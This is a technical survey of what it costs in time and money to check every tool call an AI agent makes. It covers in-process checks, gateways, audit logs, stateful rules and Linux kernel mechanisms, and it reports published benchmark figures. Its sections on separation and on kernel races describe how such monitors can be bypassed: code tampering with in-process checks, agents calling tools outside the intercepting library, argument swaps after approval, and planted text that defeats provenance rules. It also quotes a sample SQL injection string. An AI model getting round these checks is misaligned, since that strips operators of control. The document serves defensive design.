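# The cost of checking every tool call an AI agent makes

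## What checking every tool call means, and where an agent's time goes

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that can act for it. The model produces only text, so to read a file, run a program or send a request over the network, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function, command or remote service and supplies the arguments. The software around the model, called the *harness*, extracts the request from the model's output, carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do assistants that handle mail and calendars.

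An agent can also do damage through its tool calls. It may delete the wrong directory by mistake, or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page (a *prompt injection*). One safeguard is *per-action mediation*, which checks each action before it takes effect and can allow, change or stop it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) argues that the platform under the agent should "intercept and authorize every action", because a platform can enforce a rule that a model might ignore if it were only written in the prompt. The usual objection is that a delay nobody would notice once could make an agent useless if it recurs a thousand times a day. How much the delay matters depends on the kind of check, the number of calls, and how long the calls take without it.

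### One command, from the model to the kernel

Suppose a coding agent finds that a Python library is missing and writes a call to its shell tool with the command `pip install requests`, which tells Python's package installer to download the library. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop around such a call as an algorithm. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model and parses the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends its output to the conversation and repeats the loop until the task ends or it reaches a step limit.

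The earliest check can come just after parsing, when code inside the harness compares the command with a list of permitted ones before anything runs. This *in-process check* runs in the same program and memory as the harness, which makes it fast but also exposes it to anything that goes wrong there. At this point the harness can also hold the command back and ask a second AI model (*model review*) or a person whether to allow it.

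Some operators route the call through a *gateway*, a separate process between the harness and its tools. The gateway can apply the same rules as an in-process check, but it holds them in its own memory, where a bug or an attack inside the harness can't reach them. Each check then requires a message to the gateway and back.

Then the command runs, perhaps in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and processes it can reach. Building the sandbox takes time, either on every call or once per task.

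From here on, the command string shows very little of what happens. The shell starts pip, and pip opens a connection to a package server, downloads an archive, writes files and may run installation code that came with the package. None of these steps passes back through the harness, but they all pass through the operating system kernel, the core program that controls the machine's files, connections and processes. A program can obtain those only by making a request to the kernel, called a *system call*. A *kernel-mediated check* applies a rule before the kernel grants the request. When the command finishes, the harness collects the output for the model. A filter at this point can still remove a hostile instruction from the output, but the installation has already happened.

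What counts as "one action" therefore depends on where the check is placed. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) counted how often agents asked the Linux kernel to start a program (the execve system call) during a single tool call. The median was 3.0 in CAMEL, 51.6 in SWE-agent and 117.2 in MetaGPT, three agent frameworks working on the same tasks. A check in the harness makes one decision per tool call, while a check on program starts typically makes between three and more than a hundred, depending on the framework, not counting checks on files or connections.

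### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard for judging such checks dates from 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force had to plan for computers that people with different security clearances would share. The main threat it considered was a legitimate user who writes hostile programs, and an agent under prompt injection is in a similar position. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program refers to another program, to data or to a device, the system checks that reference against a list of what the user or program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

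Anderson required the mechanism that does the comparing to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine, the Honeywell 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. For input and output, though, the program relied on the operating system, which did the work with the memory check suspended. Any code that runs with the check off becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. The operating system could not meet them, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

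Saltzer and Schroeder state much the same requirement as a design principle, *complete mediation*, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that every action must pass the check before it reaches its target. A rule that reads only command strings doesn't meet this requirement in the pip example, because it doesn't check anything the installer does after it starts.

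Agent software also often leaves its checks open to tampering. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used general-purpose agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, file access control ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over that code has a way to reach the access control. Security instructions in the prompt are weaker still, since only the model applies them and later text can override them.

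Model review and human approval don't meet Anderson's definition of a reference monitor, because nobody can completely test a person or a network with billions of parameters. They may still catch a harmful command that satisfies every written rule, which is a reason to use them alongside a small mechanism rather than in place of it.

Anderson also raised efficiency at the start, observing that it becomes important when designers turn the model into a working mechanism. A software check might suit a system that only answered database queries, but a machine on which users run arbitrary programs would need help from the hardware. An agent with a shell belongs to the second kind because it can run arbitrary programs.

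### What a check costs

Benchmarks usually report latency, the delay that a check adds. Checks also use processor time and memory, which matters to anyone who runs many agents on one machine, even if no single agent slows down noticeably.

Model review adds tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) priced about 4,300 real Claude Code and Codex sessions at list prices. The median step, meaning one model output with any tool calls in it, cost 7 cents, and 59.5% of all spending went on rereading earlier context. A reviewer model that read as much context as the agent, at the same prices, would add a cost of the same order. Most of the savings in model review therefore have to come from using smaller models or shorter excerpts.

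A check also delays an agent when it blocks harmless work. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and the *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to deny any access that isn't explicitly permitted. This is sound advice, but it raises the false positive rate by blocking sensible actions that nobody foresaw. Each such block adds at least one more model turn. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model took an average of 11.5 seconds per step, so a false positive rate of 1% would add an average of roughly a tenth of a second per harmless call, which can exceed the running time of the check itself.

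People do the remaining work. They read approval requests and update the rules as projects, tools and servers change. Latency figures don't include the time spent updating rules. Saltzer and Schroeder considered how permissions are changed at least as important as how they are stated, because a program that can request new permissions makes the permission system much harder to reason about. An agent that keeps discovering new tools can request new permissions too, so it creates the same problem.

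For time alone, a simple formula covers most cases:

added time = calls × (check time + isolation time) + escalated calls × review time

The quick check escalates some calls to a slower reviewer, and the share of all calls it escalates is the *escalation rate*. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each call takes 1 millisecond to check against the rules and 100 milliseconds to isolate, and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing the one call that is escalated. (These are round numbers, not measurements.) The rule checks add 0.1 seconds in total, isolation adds 10 seconds, and the review adds 30 seconds. If every call were escalated, review would take 50 minutes.

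An operator who builds one sandbox per task should count the isolation time once in the formula instead of multiplying it. Parallel calls overlap, but this changes little in practice, since Zhu and colleagues counted only 1.2 tool calls per step. The formula also needs a separate term for extra turns after a false positive.

Review time can also mean either the seconds a person spends reading or the time the agent waits for an answer, which may be much longer. The same sessions offer a rough guide to that wait. The median time before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes because people go to lunch or go home. These were pauses between requests, so someone watching for an approval prompt would presumably answer sooner, though an agent left running overnight would wait until morning.

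### Medians and tails

Engineers usually report latency as percentiles. The *p50*, or median, describes a typical call: half of the measured calls finish within that time. The *p99* is the time within which 99 in 100 calls finish, so only the slowest 1% take longer.

Zhu and colleagues have a good example in 253,391 Codex tool calls. They took the whole span from call to result and subtracted the execution time that Codex itself had logged. The remainder covers everything around the execution, which can include permission approval, scheduling and shell start-up. It had a p50 of 0.13 seconds, a p90 of 0.24 and a p99 of 10.0, with a mean of 1.11 seconds. Anyone who multiplied the number of calls by the median would arrive at about 9 hours. The actual total was 77.8 hours, close to a fifth of all the time that those tool calls took. Totals need means, and a check that advertises only its median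 may leave out most of its cost. (Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals of shell commands cause the long tail, but offer this as a hypothesis.)

Only one call in a hundred is slower than the p99, but if slow calls occur independently, a session of 100 calls has a 63% chance of including at least one.

### Where the time goes without extra checks

Judging how much time checks add requires knowing how long an agent's run already takes. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software repair, using a single 24-core machine with each task in its own container. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor, then repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, for a total of 144 runs. The median run lasted 8.1 minutes. The model accounted for 40–45% of the time, tool calls for 13–24%,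 and start-up for 31–48%.

Start-up takes a surprisingly large share of the time, and part of that is already time spent on security. Most of it went to Podman, the container software, which had to remap user identities across container images of 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes; the rest went to launching Claude Code. An agent that runs directly on a developer's laptop avoids the container delay. Excluding start-up, tools took an average of 19.8% of the time with Haiku and 34.9% with GLM, and the share in individual tasks ranged from 0% to 86%.

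Hong tested more software on fewer tasks, running 10 agent frameworks on 11 tasks from the same benchmark, with the model running remotely at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Waiting for the model took between 47% of run time (in Agno) and 78% (in Swarm), and tools took about 22% to 43%. The median call took 2.9 milliseconds for grep, which searches text, 40.7 for Python and 4,212 for pip. Times for the same command also varied by framework, with Python calls taking about 30 milliseconds in MetaGPT and 333 in LangGraph.

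The average of 4 to 6 seconds per shell command that Zheng and colleagues found is compatible with these figures, because it covers all shell commands, including test suites, which run long and took up the largest part of the shell time in their runs.

In the everyday sessions of *TraceLab*, the balance shifts towards tools, which took 59.8% of the time between a user's request and the agent's answer, against 41.0% for the model (the two overlap a little). Much of this comes from a few very slow calls. Those longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. Some of them are hardly ordinary tool work, since the category includes questions to the user and whole sub-agents. For Claude Code, *TraceLab* had to measure tool time from the call to the result, so it presumably includes any wait for approval. If so, the baseline already contains some of the checking time that we want to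 compare with it.

A percentage overhead means little by itself because it depends on how long the baseline takes. The table applies the same two illustrative delays, 1 millisecond for a check and 100 milliseconds for isolation on every call, to four baselines.

| Baseline | Duration | 1 ms check | 100 ms isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median grep call (Hong) | 2.9 ms | 34% | 3,400% |
| Median Python call (Hong) | 40.7 ms | 2.5% | 246% |
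| Median pip call (Hong) | 4,212 ms | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| Median task, assuming 100 calls (Zheng and colleagues) | 8.1 min | 0.02% | 2.1% |

A critic of per-action isolation can accurately put its overhead at 3,400% and a vendor at 2.1%, because they use different baselines. For a user waiting for a finished task, the whole task is the better baseline, since quick calls add almost nothing to the total time. In Zhu and colleagues' Claude sessions, calls under one second made up 70% of calls but less than 1% of tool time. For a program that runs grep in a tight loop, the first row matters more.

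Estimates of the slowdown from checking can also mislead, depending on whether they count idle time. Sessions in *TraceLab* stayed open for 8.2 hours on average, but the model and the tools were active for only about 40 minutes of that. A check that added one second to each of 100 calls would increase the open time by 0.3% and the active time by about 4%.

Small overheads are also hard to measure on whole tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times under the same conditions and got 402, 222 and 259 seconds, because the model took different steps each time. With that much variation, a handful of runs cannot detect an extra 10 seconds. Measuring a single check reliably requires timing it directly or replaying a fixed sequence of calls.

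### How many calls there are

The best count for everyday work also comes from Zhu and colleagues, who collected 432,510 tool calls in 4,265 sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026.

| Tool calls | Mean | Median | p90 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 101.4 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Per user request | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |

The sessions come from the researchers' own daily use of coding agents, so sessions in other professions may look quite different. Benchmarks fall between the two rows. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the logic of running games, six recent models averaged between 34.1 (Kimi K3) and 56.9 (Qwen 3.8 Max) calls per session. Claude Opus 5 averaged 51.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47.3.

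The number of calls to use in the formula depends on the question. An operator adding up delay across many sessions needs the mean, about 100 calls. The median of 25 gives a user a better idea of an ordinary session, and anyone planning for long autonomous runs must allow for 1,000 or more.

The calls also differ in how much is at stake. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers 1,996,558 tool calls by real users' coding agents. These agents mostly read and search early in a request. The last call before the agent's written answer is most often a git or GitHub command, which typically records the changes or sends them to a shared server. A few calls, often late ones, account for much of what is at stake, and an average cost per call doesn't show this.

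Human review is hardest in the long sessions. Over 1,438 calls, the 1-millisecond check from the earlier example adds less than a second and a half. A person who spent 30 seconds on one call in a hundred would be interrupted about 14 times and spend 7 minutes reading. Reviewing every call at that rate would take 12 hours, even without *approval fatigue*, the fall in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate.

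## Checks inside the agent's process and in a separate gateway

An in-process check is usually a function that the harness calls just before it runs a tool. For the command `pip install requests`, the harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the function and waits for a decision. The function first parses the arguments. A rule that permits anything beginning with `pip install` also permits `pip install requests; rm -rf ~/work`, so a well-written check splits the line into separate commands before comparing each one with the rules. It then returns a decision to allow, change or block the call, or to hold it for a reviewer. Finally, it logs the call and the decision.

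### Microsoft's toolkit and its "kernel"

The Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages from Microsoft, works this way. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) compares a bare action with one that passes through a rule engine, a second set of rules about how far to trust the agent, a privilege check and an audit log. The full stack added 0.069 milliseconds at the median and 0.416 at the 99th percentile. Matching the action against ten rules took 0.006 milliseconds of the median. Writing the audit record took 0.047, or 68%, because the log is built to reveal tampering. The program computes a cryptographic hash of each record and combines it with the hashes of earlier ones, so altering a record later leaves a mismatch. Microsoft puts the total at about 0.02 milliseconds if the log is a plain list instead.

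The test ran on one Windows 11 machine with Python 3.12.8 and repeated most operations 1,000 times after 100 warm-up runs. Everything ran in one process, with no disk or network access, and the "action" only built a small data structure. These conditions isolate the time the check takes well, but the audit record never reached a disk, so a crash would have erased it. The p99 is also imprecise because it depends on the ten slowest of 1,000 runs. The audit write alone had a p99 of 0.443 milliseconds, slightly higher than that of the full stack, which includes the write.

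Longer rule lists add little time. Evaluation took 0.005 milliseconds with one rule and 0.019 milliseconds with 100. At that rate of increase, 10,000 rules would take about 1.4 milliseconds.

Microsoft (2026) compares the rule engine to an operating system kernel ("Think of it as the kernel for AI agents"), but this is only an analogy. A kernel is hard to bypass because the processor stops other programs from touching its memory, whereas the toolkit's engine is Python code running alongside the agent. The third-party guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* places the engine in "the Python middleware layer" and notes that the project's documentation recommends a separate container for each agent where operators need isolation at the operating system level.

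The same announcement gives a 99th-percentile latency below 0.1 milliseconds, but Microsoft says elsewhere that this covers only rule evaluation. When agents exchange signed messages, verifying a signature adds 1 to 3 milliseconds, at least 14 times the whole stack's median latency in the benchmark.

The amount of text that a check has to search can matter more than the number of rules. Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed two functions that an agent framework called openjiuwen runs around every model call. They repeated each test 10,000 times with a stand-in for the model. The test loop took an average of 12 microseconds (millionths of a second) when empty, 109 with a function that repairs failed tool calls, and 241 with one that searches the prompt for secrets such as account numbers and removes them. Neither function decides whether a call may run, so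 these figures measure only the time added by attaching this sort of code to an agent. The repair function had nothing to repair in the test, and with a real failure it would have to wait seconds for a model.

At these speeds, the checks barely slow down even very long sessions. The 99th percentile in Zhu and colleagues' sessions was 1,438 calls, and Microsoft's full stack would add about a tenth of a second in total over that many calls.

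### What a gateway adds

With a gateway, the harness has to encode the call as text, usually JSON, and send it over a connection. The gateway decodes the call, applies the rules, stores a record and returns its decision.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe such a gateway in detail. To install it, a developer adds one line to the agent's program, which replaces functions in the libraries that connect the program to model providers. When a model's reply contains a tool call, the replacement function sends the name and arguments to the gateway over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and holds the call back. The gateway then works in stages:

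1. It collects every piece of text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker might bury a command where a shallow check would miss it. If there is too much text to collect, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It searches the text for 22 patterns typical of attacks. One example is `SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --`, which begins as a harmless database query and then deletes a table.
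3. It tests the call against the operator's own rules.

Calls of low or medium risk go ahead, those that violate a rule fail, and the rest wait for a person.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local machine, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, with a p99 of 23.1. A chart in the same paper gives 8.1 and 20.8, so these figures are approximate. Yuan and colleagues include the HTTP round trip, the text search and the rules, but they don't mention the audit record, which may add more time. A gateway on another machine would also add network delay.

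False positives probably add more delay than the checks themselves. Aegis stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If each one leads to an extra 11.5-second model turn, false positives add an average of about 140 milliseconds per harmless call, or 17 times the median delay of the check. All six were database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common attack. An agent that mostly queries databases would presumably have more of these false positives. An operator can make exceptions for particular tools, but each exception could also let a real attack through.

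Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a collection that Yuan and colleagues assembled from published techniques. This is a fair test of whether the patterns work on the attacks they describe, but it gives little information about the false negative rate against someone who has read the list of patterns. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get through.

Calls that wait for a person take far longer, partly because the agent's program checks the gateway for the reviewer's decision only every two seconds. Even an instant decision would delay the agent by about a second on average.

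*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) separates the model further from the execution of its actions. In the prototype, which manages cloud infrastructure, the model fills in a form with an action type, a target, parameters and a justification, and never writes a command that could run directly. For example, it might ask to shut down "Node-A7x" because of memory exhaustion. That name is a temporary label that only the gateway can translate into a real machine. The gateway looks up the machine's actual state, applies the rules and checks the justification against that state. If the model asks to shut down a server because of high processor load, but the monitoring data show a load of 15%, the gateway refuses.

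The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, with a p95 of 21.7. He and Yu divide the median as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Translate the label and fetch the current state | 2.1 ms |
| Evaluate the rules | 6.8 ms |
| Compare the justification with the state | 2.3 ms |
| Hash the record and prepare it for the ledger | 1.2 ms |

Timing started when the request reached the gateway, so it excludes the trip from the agent and back. Rule evaluation took about a thousand times as long as in Microsoft's benchmark. He and Yu used Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule engine with its own language, while Microsoft timed a simple matcher for YAML and JSON rules. Microsoft's toolkit can also use Open Policy Agent's language, but rules written in it are unlikely to run as fast as the matcher's.

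The workload consisted of 10,000 simulated requests, 7,500 routine and 2,500 unsafe. The rules stopped 93% of the unsafe requests, the comparison with the facts stopped the other 7%, and all the routine requests went ahead. This perfect score suggests that the simulated requests were easy to tell apart. The timings are more useful, because the time to evaluate a rule shouldn't depend much on whether the request came from a real agent.

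He and Yu also cite a median of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, another scheme that authorises tool calls in advance. One gateway can therefore be several times faster than another that does broadly similar work.

### The cost of a durable record

An audit record is most useful after something has gone wrong, when the agent's process may have crashed. A durable record has to reach storage that survives the crash, and to cover every action, it has to get there before the action starts.

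*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) compares the two kinds of record within one system. It measured the same three checks in a small test program that kept everything in memory and in a pilot product for financial institutions. The *approval check* looks up whether a call needs somebody's permission, and the *leak check* searches outgoing data for confidential material.

| Check | In memory | Pilot product |
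|---|---|---|
| Approval check | 0.001–0.002 ms | 1.27 ms |
| Leak check | 0.005–0.007 ms | 3.68 ms |
| Audit write | 0.039–0.056 ms | 6.34 ms |

The audit write in memory took about as long as Microsoft's 0.047 milliseconds, which is reassuring because both programs chain hashes in much the same way. Writing to a database took more than a hundred times as long. The product figures rest on few observations (20 for the audit write, 34 for the approval check). The audit write took 8.87 milliseconds when the agent worked in the product's other mode. The approval figure covers only the lookup, and Xi separately lists the wait for approval, which added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per round.

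Even so, the checks took up only 0.11% of a 63-second round of work, because the model accounted for nearly all of the time. An operator with many agents may reach a different limit. Each record in a hash chain contains the hash of the one before, so records must be written in sequence. At 6.34 milliseconds per write, a single chain could take about 158 records a second unless the software groups several into one write. Xi ran 50 checks at once without any slowdown, but each had its own ledger, so the test didn't cover this bottleneck. Giving every agent its own chain avoids the bottleneck, but the chains then no longer establish the order of events across agents.

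None of the gateway measurements covers everything an operator would want. The Aegis measurement includes the round trip but may not include the record, while the one for Sovereign Agentic Loops includes a record but not the round trip. Adding the time for Xi's database write to the Aegis figure gives roughly 15 milliseconds for a local gateway with a durable log. The table compares the designs over 100 calls, which is close to the average number per session in Zhu and colleagues' data.

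| Check | Median per call | Over 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit, full stack in memory (Microsoft) | 0.069 ms | 0.007 s |
| Removal of secrets, in memory (Sidik and colleagues) | 0.22 ms | 0.02 s |
| Aegis (Yuan and colleagues) | 8.3 ms | 0.8 s |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops (He and Yu) | 12.4 ms | 1.2 s |
| Local gateway with a database record (estimate) | about 15 ms | 1.5 s |

Totals based on medians are somewhat too low, but even slow checks add little time here. If Aegis added its 99th-percentile delay to every call, 100 calls would take 2.3 seconds longer, which is about 0.5% of the median task of 8.1 minutes in Zheng and colleagues' runs. But Aegis would nearly quadruple the running time of the median grep call.

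### Rules that need the history of calls

Microsoft describes its rule engine as stateless, meaning that each decision depends only on the current call. A stateless rule can block payments above 1,000 dollars, but it can't stop an agent from making ten payments of 900 dollars. That requires a *stateful rule*, which also uses a record of earlier calls. Such a rule can limit how often an action happens, require that somebody approved it first, or require that an account number came from a trusted source.

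The difference matters because an attack can consist of steps that each look harmless. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules about history in a formal logic. The rule about deletions reads:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

At all times (□) and for every object *a*, if a call destroys *a*, somebody must have approved it at some earlier point (⧫). The other rules likewise require earlier approval for payments, outgoing messages, changes of settings and the removal of protections. Kekatos and colleagues then applied the rules to recordings of agents under attack. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 multi-step attacks from the STAC collection and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%) and 79.2% of harmless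 banking tasks.

A false positive rate this high rules out automatic blocking, but it came from missing data rather than faulty logic. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the condition "somebody approved it earlier" could never hold, and the rules flagged every payment and every outgoing message. Without the right history, a stateful rule works like a crude stateless one. Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard record with twelve fields to supply that history. For such rules to work, operators have to log when each call happened, who approved what, and where each argument came from.

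An attacker can also tamper with the history. Some rules checked whether a payee's details came from a legitimate source. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line of text in the recordings, which defeated a naive version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack failed when they tied each value to the lookup that produced it, and the rule flagged no more harmless runs than before.

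They only replayed recordings, so their study doesn't show how long a live agent would wait for a stateful check. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) takes up that question. It presents a rule language and a monitor that enforces it, and proves properties of the monitor's core in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In its main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report once. The monitor labels every result and records which call produced it. When the agent tries to send something, the monitor checks that the text came from the approved filter, that the address came from the company directory and that the permission to send is still unused. It marks the permission as used before the mail tool runs. If sending fails, the permission stays used, because the mail may have gone out anyway. This is safe, but it also blocks a legitimate retry.

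All this memory adds very little time. In workflows of three to five calls, the median workflow took 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds, including the tools themselves, so each call took about a millisecond at most. Setting up the rules added 22 milliseconds once per task. The core runs as a separate process, and a version written entirely in Python was 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds faster per workflow. Crossing a process boundary on the same machine therefore adds about half a millisecond or less per call, and the 8.3 milliseconds in Aegis must come mostly from HTTP and the checks.

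The monitor must handle calls one at a time, because two simultaneous calls could otherwise both use up the same permission. This causes little delay when agents make about 1.2 calls per step, as in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, but it would slow a harness that sends many calls in parallel.

The larger burden falls on people when they change the rules. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under a first permission and file A once under a second, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. Now someone makes a seemingly harmless change, widening the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete B afterward, and a legitimate task fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which nobody intended. Shivakumar and colleagues built a tool that checks whether a rule change breaks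 legitimate workflows. Of 51 rule changes that they wrote themselves, 21 kept every legitimate workflow intact. The tool certified all 21 and none of the other 30, and a typical check took about a tenth of a second. Searching for forbidden sequences takes much longer as workflows grow, from 0.8 seconds for six events to 154 seconds for eight.

With live models, the monitor worked as intended but did no better than simpler code. Without a guard, an agent based on the model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks. It never sent the report with Agenra or with a guard that the researchers had written by hand for this one task. The attacks left the agent completing its actual task in only 5 of 20 runs without a guard, and neither guard lowered that number. For a single fixed task, a few lines of ordinary code may therefore be enough, while a rule language becomes useful when somebody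 has to keep changing the rules.

Neither kind of rule can enforce a policy that depends on what text means, such as a ban on insulting messages or misleading summaries. An operator who wants to check for these needs another AI model or a person.

### What separation protects, and what both designs miss

A gateway is slower than an in-process check that applies the same rules, but it is protected from the agent's own process. Any code that runs in the same process as a check can replace the check, change its rules or edit its log. A model that only writes text can't do this directly. It needs a way to run code there, such as a malicious plugin or a tool that executes Python inside the harness. Disabling the check would then be easy with a tool like Aegis, because a single line installs it by replacing functions in third-party libraries, and another line could restore the originals.

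A gateway keeps its rules, its log and its record of used permissions out of reach of such code. Whether it can also stop the code from acting depends on who holds the credentials. In Aegis, the function that intercepts calls runs inside the agent's program, and the agent can still reach its tools directly. An attacker who avoids the interception can therefore bypass the gateway without tampering with it. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the libraries it has modified.

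He and Yu close this route by giving only the gateway the passwords and keys that can change anything. After the gateway approves a request, it issues a short-lived credential for that one action. An agent that skips the gateway can still send a request to the cloud provider, but the provider will refuse it. This comes much closer to complete mediation, as long as nobody leaves an old key on the agent's machine. The gateway also needs some extra time to obtain the temporary credential, and the breakdown of the 12.4 milliseconds has no entry for that step.

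The method works for remote services, which require credentials. It is much less effective for a shell on the agent's own machine, where a program can delete files without a credential from the gateway.

A gateway can also fail on its own. The prototype by He and Yu denies a request whenever it can't complete a check, so an outage stops the agent. The alternative is to let calls through unchecked during an outage, which gives an attacker a reason to cause one.

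Tool calls can bypass a check without any attack. When Xi tried to time the approval check in the pilot product's scripted procedures, the timer recorded nothing because tool calls in those procedures never reached the check. The developers had attached it in only one place, in the product's other mode of working. The leak check and the audit log did cover the scripted calls. A simple test that compares the number of times each check runs with the number of tool calls would reveal such a gap.

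Finally, both designs rely on what a tool call declares. As in the pip example, the check receives only a tool's name and arguments, while the effects depend on the code behind the name. Shivakumar and colleagues state explicitly that the developer must list every effect a tool can have. They also tested a tool that handled several operations at once and whose declaration omitted some of its effects. The monitor let the call through because the declared effects were permitted, and the tool performed an undeclared deletion.

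## Checks enforced by the operating system kernel

A check in the kernel also covers what a command does after it starts, such as running the installation code in the pip example. It could stop the undeclared deletion that Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor missed, if the tool ran on the same machine.

Linux has four mechanisms for checking such requests.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What it can inspect | Does the request leave the kernel? |
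|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Every system call | The number of the call and its raw arguments | No |
| Landlock | Access to files and TCP ports, and some messages between processes | The actual file or port | No |
| Seccomp notification | The calls that a filter selects | Anything the supervisor can read, including the program's memory | Yes |
| eBPF program on a security hook | The operation that the hook guards, such as starting a program | The kernel's own data about the process and its target, and stored history | No |

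A *seccomp filter* is a short program that a process installs on itself before it runs untrusted code. Every process it then starts inherits the filter and can't remove it. The filter can compare numbers, but it can't read what is stored at a memory address. When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name, not the name itself. A filter can therefore stop pip from restarting the machine, but it can't stop pip from reading one particular file while allowing it to read others.

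*Landlock* can protect a particular file. The operator lists the directories that a program may read or change and the network ports it may use. The kernel applies the list after following the path to an actual file, so a symbolic link with a harmless name can't bypass the rule. For connections, though, Landlock checks only the port, so a rule that lets pip reach a package server on port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, also lets it reach an attacker's server on the same port.

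With *seccomp notification*, the filter leaves the decision to a *supervisor*, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. The kernel pauses the program and passes the request to the supervisor, which can read the program's memory to find out which server pip is trying to reach and can apply any rule a programmer can write. *AgentBouncer* (2026) sends all file, program-start, network and process-management calls to a supervisor and uses a language model as the arbiter.

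*eBPF* lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. Some of these programs attach to *security hooks*, the points where the kernel calls its security modules to check whether an operation is allowed, just before performing it. An eBPF program can store information between events, so it can enforce stateful rules without leaving the kernel. Loading one generally requires administrator rights, but using the other three mechanisms doesn't.

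### When an argument changes after the check

The kernel can carry out a different request from the one a supervisor approved. Suppose a program tries to connect to a server. It stores the server's IP address in its memory and passes the kernel the location of that memory. The supervisor reads the IP address, confirms that it is on the list of permitted servers and lets the request continue. The kernel then reads the IP address from the same memory, but by then another thread of the program may have replaced it with an attacker's.

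This is a *check-to-use race*, which is why the manual page for notification, *seccomp unotify.2* from Linux man-pages, describes the mechanism as "not intended as a method implementing security policy". The program can also abandon a request at any moment. According to a change note in Linux man-pages (2021), a supervisor must therefore check that the request is still valid each time it reads the program's memory, after the read and before using the data.

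Landlock doesn't have this problem because the kernel checks the same file that it then opens. A supervisor needs extra work to be equally safe. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox for agents' commands that handles network requests and program starts differently:

- For a network request, the supervisor copies the IP address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, through a duplicate of the program's socket. The kernel never goes back to the program's memory.
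- For a program start, the supervisor can't act in the program's place. It instead stops every thread and process that could alter the arguments, reads them, and keeps everything frozen until the new program has started. It must track each process from its creation to know which ones to stop. If the machine's settings prevent this, Sandlock refuses to start the program.

Sandlock doesn't let the supervisor judge file paths at all. It leaves them to Landlock.

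### What it costs to leave the kernel

Sandlock applies each rule at the earliest point where it can do so safely. Rules about directories, ports and forbidden system calls don't depend on what the program does later, so Landlock and the seccomp filter enforce them. The supervisor handles rules about particular hosts and web requests, and a few jobs such as counting processes.

Wang and Zheng tested it on a modest computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They compared it with the bare machine and with Docker, which is widely used container software. Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory. The last two rows show the time for a 256-byte message and its reply.

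| Test | Bare machine | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of bare machine |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of bare machine |
| Redis p99 | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | about 3 times bare machine |
| Message and reply, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |
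| Message and reply, p99 | 33 µs | 114 µs | not given |

Sandlock's default fixed rules did not measurably slow Redis in the test. Redis even read slightly faster inside the sandbox, which can only be noise. However, the test is favourable to Sandlock because Redis spends its time moving data over connections that are already open, while an agent's commands start many short programs and open many files.

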